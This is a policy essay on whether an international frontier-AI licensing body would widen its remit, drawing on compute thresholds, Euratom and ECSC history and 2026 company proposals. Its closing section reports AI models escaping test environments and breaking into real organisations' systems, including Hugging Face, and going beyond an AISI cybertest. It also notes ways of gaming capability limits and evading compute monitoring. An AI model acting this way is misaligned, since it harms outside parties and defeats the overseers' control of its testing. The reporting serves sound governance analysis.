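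Scher and colleagues use 3 for *g*, but nobody knows the true value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling price of running models, which differs from the cost of training them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. It tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, and finds that the compute required halves every two months.

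Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these methods and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It calls the evidence shoddy. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, benchmarks go out of date quickly, and most estimates leave out the later stages of training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

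The table applies this range to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The last column shows how long that training would take on 16 H100s running at half speed, the largest group of chips that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Today it would take about 400 years.

| Yearly gain (*g*) | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | About 50 years |
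| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 15 years |
| 10 | 10²³ | About 5 months |
| 50 | 8 × 10²⁰ | About 28 hours |

The uncertainty about *g* is enough to change the policy. If *g* is 3, the body has years to lower its threshold and can keep monitoring large data centres. If *g* is 10, chips worth half a million dollars could do in 2029 what only the largest companies could do three years earlier. The calculation favours the owner of the 16 chips, since it ignores memory limits and assumes that they know all the best methods.

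It also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small training runs as for large ones, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain came from methods that help more as compute increases. In its experiments, a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern continues at larger scales, a cap on training compute would also slow the efficiency gains that make the cap less effective over time. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10²³.

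Better training data may matter just as much, and small developers can benefit from it. One common method is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's newsletter cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. A licensed frontier model could therefore help people outside the licensing system to imitate it with less compute. The body might respond by making restrictions on who can use a model a condition of the developer's licence.

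The right threshold also depends on its purpose. If the body only wants to examine the most capable models at any time, it can raise the threshold, because the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would go from 10²⁶ to about 10²⁸ operations in three years. But if the body wants to stop anyone from training a model that can help design a virus, it has to lower the threshold, because the virus remains just as dangerous after better models appear. With *g* at 10, the threshold would fall to 10²³ operations over the same three years.

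OpenAI's proposal and most later ones aim to prevent catastrophes but concentrate on frontier models. As the threshold for a frontier model and the threshold for a dangerous one move apart, the body would have to either leave a growing number of dangerous models unsupervised or supervise many more developers. Lowering the threshold for supervision would eventually fail too, because, as Barnett points out, compute limits would become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

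### Which new powers the body would need

The frontier-AI body might need to know who owns large numbers of chips even if the threshold never changed, because a developer could avoid a licence by training in an unreported data centre. The body's goal therefore depends heavily on chip tracking. Governments should find the case for tracking easy to understand, since they already control exports of chips and chipmaking machines.

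It is less certain that governments would give the job to this body. The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports, and the United States decides which countries may buy Nvidia's best chips. Both might prefer to keep those powers and share only their records. The body would then get most of the information it needs without widening its remit. It would have a better case for taking over the job if members suspected each other of hiding chips, because none would accept a rival's records as proof.

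*Distributed training* would create pressure on the body to expand beyond chips. If developers learned to train one model across many small groups of chips, each group could stay below the size that inspectors monitor. Barnett suggests several responses. Limiting the memory of unmonitored groups would only be a stricter rule about chips, but asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers between sites would take the body into telecommunications.

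Limits on research would be a much larger step. They would affect universities and people who had never trained a large model, and governments would have to trust foreign officials to decide which ideas were too dangerous to work on. Barnett argues that some limits would be needed to hold back AI progress for more than a few months. A licensing body could reasonably settle for a shorter delay, for example to help governments prepare for each new capability. Most governments would probably rather accept a threshold that becomes less effective over time than restrict what their scientists can study.

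These additions would involve the body with factories, customs offices and research laboratories, but not with sectors that use AI, such as hospitals and schools. Both arguments about chips are therefore partly right. The threshold gives the body little reason to regulate what people do with AI, but enforcing it could still extend the body's remit to subjects that the founding treaty left to governments.

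### Pax Silica and the supply of minerals and energy

Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, seems at first to show chip policy spreading in this way. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026 (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026). The EU joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The initiative now covers minerals, energy, factories and data centres as well as chips.

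Bean, in *An Unstructured U.S. Critical Mineral Strategy Takes Shape*, calls its mandate "wide and getting wider". Bean thinks the members added energy security because the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil and gas, was closed, and because AI needs so much electricity. This sounds like functional spillover helped by an outside event, since chips need power to run and the closure made governments notice.

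But the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the founding text, already listed energy, the refining and processing of minerals, transport, advanced manufacturing and AI models among the fields in which the signatories want to cooperate. The crisis may have made energy a higher priority, but the governments had included it from the start. The initiative's written scope has hardly grown, although its membership and activities have.

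Some of those activities are new. In March 2026 the American government announced a supply-chain fund with an initial $250 million, which it hopes private investors will help increase to $1 trillion. In June it announced a "Pax Pass" for members that ship valuable AI supply-chain goods, as The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports. Both carry out the original plan. The declaration gives no common body the power to bind a government or a company, so there is little authority to extend.

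The United States has also used other bodies for closely related work. Bean lists FORGE, a group of countries that plans to set minimum prices for minerals, and Project Vault, a $12 billion American stockpile. Australia, India, Japan and the United States also have a joint minerals programme. If the links between chips and minerals favoured a single organisation, Washington might have put all these schemes under Pax Silica. Bean complains that nobody coordinates them, which is a common result of spill-around.

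Pax Silica is also a poor guide to the frontier-AI body because its members want more chips, so a shortage of minerals or electricity hinders them. Such a shortage wouldn't hinder a body that limits training, and might even make its job easier. That body would need to know where the chips were, but it could leave mines and power stations to others.

### Euratom's control of nuclear fuel

The closest historical case of an international body with legal control over a scarce input is Euratom, the atomic energy community that the six ECSC members founded alongside the EEC. The European Parliament's 2002 study of the Euratom treaty reports that in 1955 and early 1956 many of Euratom's supporters thought it had a better chance than the common market. Jean Monnet believed that nuclear energy was so new that governments had no national interests in it to defend, and that working together on it would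 lead to political integration.

Euratom's powers over nuclear fuel were extensive on paper. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives a Supply Agency the right to buy any ore or nuclear fuel produced in the member states, and producers must offer it their output before they use, sell or store it. Only the Agency may sign supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community. If there is a shortage, it divides the supply among buyers in proportion to their orders. The Community owns the most sensitive materials, such as plutonium and enriched uranium.

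According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, France had pressed for this monopoly mainly to prevent Germany from building an independent nuclear industry and to secure cheap fuel for its own plants. Germany objected, and France accepted exceptions. Users could buy directly from abroad if the Agency could not deliver in reasonable time or could deliver only at excessive prices. Germany and the Netherlands had also hurried to sign fuel agreements with Britain in 1957, before the treaty took effect.

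The shortage that justified the monopoly soon ended. Prospectors found new uranium deposits, and the United States lost its exclusive claim to ore from the Belgian Congo. In May 1960, weeks before the Agency began work, new rules allowed buyers and sellers to negotiate directly whenever there was a surplus, then send the contract to the Agency, which had eight days to object. More than forty years later, the European Parliament's study found no sign that the Agency had ever used its right to buy.

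When the energy outlook became uncertain in the 1970s, new rules required the Euratom Supply Agency to sign each supply contract, although companies still negotiated the terms. Contracts still had to go through the Agency on its 60th anniversary, according to World Nuclear News' *Euratom Supply Agency marks diamond anniversary*. The Agency survived with a smaller role than its founders intended and never became a means of controlling the nuclear industry.

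### Why national nuclear programmes prevailed

Monnet was wrong about national interests. France already had a large nuclear programme, which in the 1960s employed as many scientists and technicians as the other five members' programmes combined. It also wanted a bomb, so it insisted that Euratom's inspectors stay out of military sites. When the inspectors asked to see the plutonium plant at Marcoule, which served both civil and military purposes, France declared it a military installation and refused. After 1964 France bought nuclear fuel abroad without Euratom's permission.

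The members could not agree on a type of reactor either. France had developed one that ran on natural uranium, which it could mine itself. Most of its partners cared more about cheap electricity than about independence, so they preferred American reactors, which used enriched uranium from the United States. CVCE's *Why the EAEC failed* adds that each government expected to get back in contracts and research centres roughly what it paid in. Euratom therefore spread its money over many small projects.

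Euratom's officials could not overcome these differences. Étienne Hirsch, who became president of its Commission in 1959, overruled French objections to spending Community money on American reactors and tried to enforce the rules on foreign fuel agreements. Charles de Gaulle refused to nominate him for another term, against the wishes of the other five members, and chose someone more cautious. Euratom lost one of its strongest leaders as a result of this attempt at cultivated spillover.

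Cheap oil also reduced the need for nuclear power. Euratom had aimed for 15,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1968, but its members had built only about 1,500. *Rethinking Nuclear Integration* dates Euratom's crisis to 1965 and describes how the organization gave up on a common industrial policy and concentrated on research in fields such as nuclear fusion.

Euratom's scope grew a little in later decades. In 1977 the member governments allowed it to lend money for nuclear power stations, which the treaty had not mentioned, and in 1994 they extended the loans to safety improvements in Eastern Europe. But for more than forty years it had no common rules on the design and operation of reactors. The functional case for such rules was strong, because a serious accident in one member state could have harmed its neighbours. Governments apparently feared that the rules would lead to European inspectors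 in sensitive national plants.

Legal control of a scarce input was therefore not enough to widen Euratom's remit, or even to give Euratom the practical control set out in the treaty. Chip suppliers are harder to replace than uranium suppliers were in 1960, because building a second TSMC takes longer than opening a mine. But better algorithms could have a similar effect to the uranium glut, by letting developers do without the chips that the body controls.

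When uranium became plentiful, Euratom's members no longer needed an agency to share it out, and they could ignore theirs at little risk. But if compute became plentiful, or dangerous models needed less of it, the frontier-AI body would lose control over developers just as the danger increased. Governments would then have a stronger reason than Euratom's members ever had to give the body new powers, provided they still believed it could prevent a catastrophe.

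Chip controls might also repeat Euratom's exception for military sites. Barnett warns that states might have many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and might be unwilling to let anyone track them. A frontier-AI body that accepted this would face the problem Euratom had at Marcoule, because a government could carry out its most advanced training runs in a building that inspectors may not enter.

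## Private companies as owners of the technology

The French state ran the plant at Marcoule, so it could shut out Euratom's inspectors on its own authority. Private companies own most frontier models and most of the data centres that train them, so the frontier-AI body would deal mainly with businesses. The ECSC also dealt with private firms, which made most of the Community's steel and mined a good part of its coal. What they wanted from the High Authority helps to show whether private owners would push an AI body to widen its remit.

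### Who owned Europe's coal and steel

Ownership varied by country and often between coal and steel. France had nationalised its coal mines just after the war but left its steel industry private. Italy had little coal, and the state controlled much of its steel production through a holding company, Finsider. In Belgium both industries were private, and so was steelmaking in Luxembourg, which had no coal. The Dutch state mined coal alongside private companies and held shares in the country's main steelworks. West Germany's mines and mills were mostly private, although the federal government owned some mines and the steelworks at Salzgitter.

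Article 83 of the Coal and Steel Community's treaty, in the text on CVCE, provides that the Community does not "in any way prejudice the regime of ownership" of the firms under its rules. A government could nationalise a steelworks or sell one without asking the High Authority. The rules applied to anyone who produced coal or steel in the six member countries, so a state mine owed the same levy as a private one and risked the same fines.

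The French and Italian governments treated steel as a national project even where steelmakers were privately owned. Alter and Steinberg describe how France lent money cheaply to its steelmakers and arranged mergers between them. Italy invested public money in the industry, and its steel output rose from 3 million tonnes in 1951 to more than 9 million in 1961.

### What the High Authority could demand of a firm

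The ECSC High Authority's *Activities of the Community* (1953) called the levy on production "the first European tax". Firms paid it directly to the High Authority, so the Authority did not have to ask six parliaments for money each year. Late payers owed up to 5% more for every quarter they delayed.

The frontier-AI body could gain financial independence like the High Authority's by charging for licences, but it would then lose income whenever it refused one. The High Authority had no such conflict, because its levy raised more money as output grew and its job was to increase output. An annual charge on large data centres would be safer than a licence fee.

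A steelmaker that broke the rules on published prices risked a fine of up to twice the value of the sales, and up to four times for a second offence. If firms merged without permission and the merger threatened competition, the High Authority could order them to separate and impose daily penalties until they did.

The treaty's closest equivalent to a licence for a training run was its control of investment. The High Authority could make firms submit their plans for new plant in advance, and it could publish an opinion on them. A firm could usually ignore that opinion. But if the project depended on subsidies or protection that the treaty prohibited, an unfavourable opinion meant the firm could fund it only with its own money. The same rule would do little to restrain AI developers, since a company like Google can pay for a training run itself.

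The High Authority could not reveal the costs or customer dealings of firms that gave it information, and a firm could sue for damages if a leak harmed it. AI developers would want at least as much protection. An inspector who leaked a training method could help a rival or, in the worst case, help someone outside the licensing system train a dangerous model.

### Companies in court

A coal or steel firm had a month to ask the Court to annul a decision that concerned it. It could also challenge a general rule if it thought the High Authority was abusing its powers in a way that harmed the firm. If the High Authority failed to take a decision that the treaty required, the firm could complain to it, then sue if two months passed without a response. However, the judges could not normally review the High Authority's assessment of the economy. The High Authority's decisions also stayed in force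 during an appeal unless the Court suspended them.

Companies used these rights. French and Italian steelmakers, for example, brought the case that ended the 2.5% leeway on published prices. Firms or governments also challenged many of the High Authority's other contentious decisions in court. Alter and Steinberg find it ironic that the High Authority became the only participant that anyone really held to the rules.

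Private lawsuits can widen a common body's powers if judges interpret its treaty generously. But a developer that has been refused a licence is much more likely to argue that the officials have gone beyond their remit. Under the ECSC's rule, a refusal would normally have stayed in force during the appeal. Without such a rule, the developer could finish training the model before the judges decided.

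### How private owners could help a remit to widen

Companies are central to political spillover because those that gain from common rules may press their governments to extend them. Managers of a state-owned firm would probably be less free to do this because they answer to a minister. Haas also expected other industries to notice what coal and steel firms had gained and ask for the same treatment.

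The treaty encouraged companies to organise. It set up a Consultative Committee of 30 to 51 members, divided equally between producers, workers, and a group of consumers and dealers. The Council chose the producers and workers from lists drawn up by their organisations. The High Authority would normally get its information through producers' associations, provided they gave workers and consumers a satisfactory say. By April 1953 the High Authority had consulted more than 500 people from the industries and their customers.

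The problem was that many companies sought advantages for themselves rather than an open market. While governments were negotiating the treaty, French steelmakers fought for favourable access to German coal, and Belgian, Dutch and Italian firms asked for subsidies and time to develop. French companies that bought steel did want an open market, as the theory predicts, because foreign steel was cheaper. But their government continued to control steel prices.

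When business was bad, firms relied on help at home. In 1959 Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands wanted the ECSC to deal with the coal surplus, but France, Germany and Italy insisted that national governments should decide. French steelmakers needed 16.4 hours of work to produce a tonne of steel in 1966, compared with 12.7 in Germany and 10 in Italy, and the French state kept uncompetitive firms in business with loans and subsidies. German steelmakers agreed to divide the market among themselves, and their banks lent to them in hard times. When Krupp, one of the most famous private firms in Europe, got into difficulty in 1967, public loans of 550 million marks rescued it.

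The ECSC eventually became more useful to the industry. It represented its member states when the United States complained about cheap European steel, and it helped manage cutbacks after a worldwide glut brought prices down. According to Alter and Steinberg, even this help did not lead companies to shift their loyalties or governments to widen the Community's powers. This is stronger evidence against Haas's theory than the early disappointments, because by then the industry had benefited from common action.

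### What AI companies asked for in 2026

AI companies have more to gain from common rules than steelmakers had. Steel is expensive to move, and most mills in the 1950s served their home markets, whereas a developer can offer the same model in a hundred countries on the same day. Frontier developers can also organise more easily because there are very few of them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a self-regulatory body for the industry, The Straits Times reported in September (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Their model is the American organisation that oversees brokers and investment firms, a private body that writes rules for its own members and works under a federal agency. The three companies have started to organise together, as Haas would have expected, but they looked to a national institution for their design.

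OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, was more international. It proposed a mechanism to make national and international standards for frontier AI compatible, along with common measurements and a shared way to report incidents. Sam Altman then told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for developers to coordinate the pace of frontier AI, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

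On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman went further, arguing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits, which could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before exceeding a limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the two men did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

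In 2023 Altman and Brockman co-wrote the proposal for an international authority with powers of inspection. Their 2026 proposal would restrict developers more, by limiting how capable their models may become, but it leaves out the authority. They may still want one, but for now their new proposal creates less demand for a common body than the 2023 one did.

The companies want shared limits because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and it said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This argument for common rules is self-interested but fairly convincing, because a developer that expects to slow down anyway has good reason to want its rivals to do the same.

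OpenAI suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, which companies rarely do.

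But Kaplan also objected that perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, before developers teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. A limit based on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also game the limit, and it would push them to put more effort into the later stage of training.

Someone has to settle disagreements like this before the companies can have a common limit. Each company would gain from a measure that favored its own models, so they might reasonably ask a neutral body to choose the measure and run the tests. That would give the frontier-AI body more authority over the models it already licenses, which is build-up, but would not give it a new subject.

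### When competitors agree to hold back

The ECSC treaty prohibited steel companies from agreeing to restrict production, technical development or investment, and it allowed fines of up to 10% of a company's annual turnover for such agreements. EU competition rules still prohibit agreements that limit "technical development", and American antitrust law could also cause difficulties for AI companies that agreed with each other to limit their products or slow down.

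Private ownership links AI safety to competition law, which is outside the frontier-AI body's remit. Rival companies may need permission to slow down together, because their agreement could be treated as a cartel. Governments would not have this problem if they owned all the frontier developers.

The link to competition policy probably wouldn't widen the body's remit, because governments have simpler options. If the body sets a limit and member states make it binding, a company that obeys is following the law and doesn't need an agreement with its competitors. If governments prefer a voluntary agreement between companies, their own competition authorities can say what they will tolerate. Governments would therefore have little reason to give an AI safety agency control over competition policy, which also covers every other industry.

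### What the companies want from national and European law

AI companies have shown in their domestic lobbying that they value a single set of rules, particularly when it replaces stricter or more varied ones. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI developers of the many state laws then under discussion, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Companies in Europe have complained that national authorities interpret the AI Act differently. Both are arguments for moving decisions to a higher level, from American states to Washington or from EU members to the AI Office, but neither requires a worldwide body.

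The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives a better idea of which subjects the companies would accept. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest.

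xAI signed only that chapter, accepting roughly the subjects that the frontier-AI body would cover and rejecting subjects outside the body's remit. If other companies thought the same way, they would support the narrow treaty and then lobby against extending it to copyright or privacy. Three companies signed every chapter, which weakens this argument, though the code is voluntary and commits them to less than a treaty with inspectors and fines would.

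Companies may be keener on extensions that place duties on others. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require companies that host models, organisations that build services on them, and users to operate AI systems securely. It also asks governments to help modernise cyber defences and to deal with old problems such as insecure software. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's own models had broken out of a security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

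This is the clearest case of a frontier developer asking for rules outside frontier AI for reasons connected with catastrophic risk. The frontier-AI body's goal also probably depends more on cybersecurity than on any other field. OpenAI has an interest in spreading the responsibility, but the connection to catastrophic risk could still be real. However, OpenAI addressed its request to governments, which already have cybersecurity agencies that could act on it. The result could easily be stronger national laws, with no change to any international body.

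Anthropic has offered a private substitute for some inspections. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would check its safety practices and report incidents, though the company could withdraw its invitation. The arrangement could make official inspection easier to introduce later, because the company would already be used to outsiders, but it could also persuade governments that they don't need inspectors.

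### Companies and their home governments

OpenAI's September proposal has a section headed "The United States should lead". Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, describes the plan in similar terms. A company may support international rules while expecting its own government to write them. American developers have good reasons to stay close to Washington, which controls exports of the chips they use, buys their products, and can defend them against foreign regulators.

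Their Chinese competitors depend on their own government at least as much. Many are private companies, but they must register their chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public in China. A Chinese developer would be unwise to campaign for an international body to take on a new subject if Beijing objected.

National security could tie a company to its home government even more closely. Suppose an American developer's model found weaknesses in a widely used encryption method. The National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, might ask the company to pause the research or continue it only with a small team the agency had approved.

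The frontier-AI body would own no part of an AI company, but it would still claim a say in what the company studied and who could know about it. A model that can break widely used encryption could cause a catastrophe, so the body would want to test for this ability before granting a licence. The American government might refuse to let foreign inspectors see the results. Other governments would want to see them because the weaknesses might be in encryption they use.

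The dispute would then be over the body's existing work. One way to end it would be to exempt research that a government calls secret, much as France secured an exemption for its military sites under Euratom. This would narrow the body's remit, and a company might welcome the exemption if it also kept rivals from learning about the company's models.

Haas's argument would be stronger if home governments could not give the companies what they wanted. American law cannot make a Chinese developer respect a capability limit, nor can Chinese law bind an American one. If OpenAI wants every frontier developer to slow down together, it will eventually need an agreement between the two governments. This gives companies a strong reason to support the creation of an international body. Once it existed, they would want it to have more members and better enforcement, but they would gain little from extending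 its remit to hospitals, jobs or privacy.

### Governments as shareholders

Some governments are also becoming part-owners. In August 2025, the American chipmaker Intel announced that the United States would invest $8.9 billion for a stake of about 10%, mostly by turning promised grants into shares. The government agreed to take no seat on the board and, with limited exceptions, to vote as the board recommended. Chinese state funds have long held shares in SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer. Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among the investors in its September 2025 funding round.

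The American and Chinese stakes support domestic chipmaking, while Qatar bought a small share of a foreign developer. None of them turns a frontier developer into a state enterprise. A minority shareholder can still profit from a company's growth, and a government that has invested public money may find it harder to tell the company to stop.

The ECSC treaty barred members of the High Authority from taking instructions from governments, and from holding any interest in the coal and steel business while in office and for three years afterwards. If the frontier-AI body left licences to officials under similar rules, a government with shares in a developer could not simply order its own representative to approve the next model. Such rules would be harder to apply in AI, because many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them work for the companies that make them and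 own shares in them.

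## Fast change in what AI can do

Companies replace their frontier models every few months, while a treaty can stay the same for decades. This difference could affect the remit of a frontier AI body in two opposite ways.

Fast change in AI might widen the body's remit by causing crises. Schmitter describes integration as a series of "crisis-provoked decisional cycles", in which each crisis makes governments decide again what a common body should do. If AI keeps surprising governments, they will often reconsider the body's remit, and each time they might extend it.

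Alternatively, the body's rules could go out of date before it has won any supporters. Companies, unions and officials need time to learn what a common body can do for them and to organise around it. If the technology has moved on by then, they will be defending rules that no longer matter.

Schmitter expects change to encourage integration up to a point. If change becomes too fast or too large for governments to make sense of, he expects them to react defensively, though he doesn't say how fast that would be. He based this view partly on fieldwork in less developed countries, where governments had trouble absorbing even welcome change.

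### From scarcity to glut

The ECSC's history tests both arguments, because its founders planned for a coal shortage and soon faced a surplus. In 1950 coal supplied roughly three-quarters of the six founding members' energy. By the late 1960s its share had fallen to about a third, and oil had become their largest source. Iron ore and steel became plentiful too. Car makers switched to thinner sheet steel, and builders used less iron in concrete.

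In 1959 France, Germany and Italy refused to allow emergency powers over coal. Those powers depended on the Council declaring a "manifest crisis", the treaty's term for a slump bad enough to justify production quotas.

The governments had another chance in the 1960s, while discussing a merger of the ECSC with the two newer communities. The High Authority published what became known as its "last will and testament". According to Alter and Steinberg, the governments replied that the ECSC was important, but still would not work with it on the steel industry's problems. De Gaulle objected to supranational solutions on principle, and Germany did not want a centrally controlled economy. Italy and the three smallest members disagreed with the High Authority's specific proposals, partly because some of their industries were more competitive than others.

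The obsolescence argument fits this period fairly well, since the surplus arrived within about six years of the common market for coal. But the governments would probably have disagreed about a slower decline too, because they had different industries to protect and different ideas about planning.

The crisis argument has less support. The coal surplus led governments to reconsider the ECSC's powers, but they decided not to change them.

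### How compulsory steel quotas became acceptable

A worldwide steel crisis began in 1974. Energy prices had risen, customers were buying less steel, and developing countries were exporting cheap steel. In the first year, steel prices inside the Community fell by 40% and export prices by half. France asked for a declaration of manifest crisis in 1975, but the other governments turned it down.

The European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's work in 1967, tried milder measures first. It monitored the market and recommended prices. In 1976 the steelmakers founded a European association, Eurofer, and the Commission strengthened it by agreeing to negotiate production quotas only through it. From 1977 Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, added minimum prices and made aid conditional on cuts in capacity.

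Some Italian, French and German firms got round these measures by giving customers rebates or delivering more steel than they had ordered, supposedly by accident. The Commission fined about twenty firms in 1978 and 1979. In 1980 the United States accused European steelmakers of dumping, meaning selling abroad at unfairly low prices. Exports to America fell, and a price war broke out in Europe.

Alter and Steinberg date the declaration of manifest crisis to 1981. The declaration allowed the Commission to impose compulsory quotas on about 80% of steel products and to regulate subsidies. Germany, the last government to object, gave way in return for a plan to phase out state aid.

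They give four reasons why governments accepted in 1981 what they had refused before:

- **A shared diagnosis.** Everyone now believed that demand would not recover to its level before 1974, and that Europe had to close some of its large steelworks for good.
- **Failed national remedies.** Governments had spent heavily since 1976 with little to show for it. They could also let officials in Brussels take the blame for closures.
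- **Outside trade pressure.** Other countries could bring complaints against the Community as a whole, and the Commission already negotiated with them on its members' behalf.
- **An expiry date.** The ECSC treaty was due to end in 2002, so governments could give the Commission unusual powers without expecting it to keep them forever.

Comparing 1981 with France's failed request in 1975 helps to rank these reasons. The treaty had the same expiry date in 1975, and the Americans had been complaining about European steel since the 1960s, although they pressed harder in 1980. The main changes by 1981 were that governments had tried and failed to solve the problem alone, and had come to agree on its cause. The expiry date seems the weakest reason, because it was still 21 years away in 1981 and Alter and Steinberg cite no minister who mentioned it.

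The quotas were build-up, since the Commission gained authority over an industry that the treaty had covered from the start. The power was not new in law, because the 1951 treaty already provided for quotas, though governments had never before agreed to use them. The steel crisis fits well with Schmitter's view that build-up would appeal most when a competent body had settled into its task and a change in one sector affected its members strongly but unequally.

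By the mid-1980s the ECSC had some of what Haas had looked for in 1958, including European associations of firms and workers that bargained with the Commission over prices and output. Many observers expected spillover to follow, but governments did not add another subject to the Commission's remit.

Even the extra authority did not last. National governments kept rescuing their own firms while the quotas were in force, and most of the emergency measures ended in 1986. When steel went into recession again in the early 1990s, firms in Italy, Spain, Portugal and eastern Germany asked the Commission to intervene. By then most governments preferred free markets and refused.

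The steel crisis supports a limited form of the crisis argument. Governments gave the Commission more authority under pressure, but they took about seven years to do so, and the added authority was temporary. The crisis also supports the obsolescence argument, since the industry's European association was formed 24 years after the ECSC, and the political mood changed before the association could make much use of its position.

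### How far AI can move in 92 months

The European Economic Community began in January 1958, 92 months after the Schuman Declaration of May 1950. One way to compare that period with the pace of AI is the *time horizon* published by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need, not the time the model spends working.

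In March 2025 the organisation estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, after adding more tasks, it estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months for models released since 2023. If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon doubles *m* ÷ *d* times in *m* months. The table applies both estimates to three European examples.

| Period | Months | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 4.3 months |
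|---|---|---|---|
| From Schuman's proposal to the ECSC treaty taking effect | 26 | About 4 | About 6 |
| From the start of the steel crisis to compulsory quotas | About 84 | 12 | About 20 |
| From Schuman's proposal to the Economic Community | 92 | About 13 | About 21 |

Over 92 months, the slower rate would multiply the horizon by about 9,000 and the faster one by more than two million. These figures are not forecasts, because the trend may not last eight years. But even if the horizon doubled only every 14 months, it would grow almost a hundredfold in the time the six governments took to get from coal and steel to a general market.

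METR's measurements cover a narrow range of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that progress is becoming harder to measure.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

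A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, the figures in the table exaggerate how quickly AI changes people's work.

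This objection applies less to the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. It measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. That increase took 13 months, half the time between the proposal of the ECSC treaty and its entry into force.

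The speed of change in AI matters for the body's remit because governments learn slowly. If they again needed seven years to agree on a diagnosis and find that national remedies didn't work, the models that started the crisis would have been replaced long before they acted, and the compute threshold could have lost much of its value. But fast change could also show governments sooner that their national remedies had failed. The events of 2026 offer some early evidence about that.

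### Models that left their tests

After OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, other companies reported similar behaviour by their own models. In *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, Dempsey cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents, although most presumably did much less harm than the break-in.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the test environment to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not discover the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It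 then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In another case, the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

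Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. The model had found information online and guessed passwords that it took to be part of the test.

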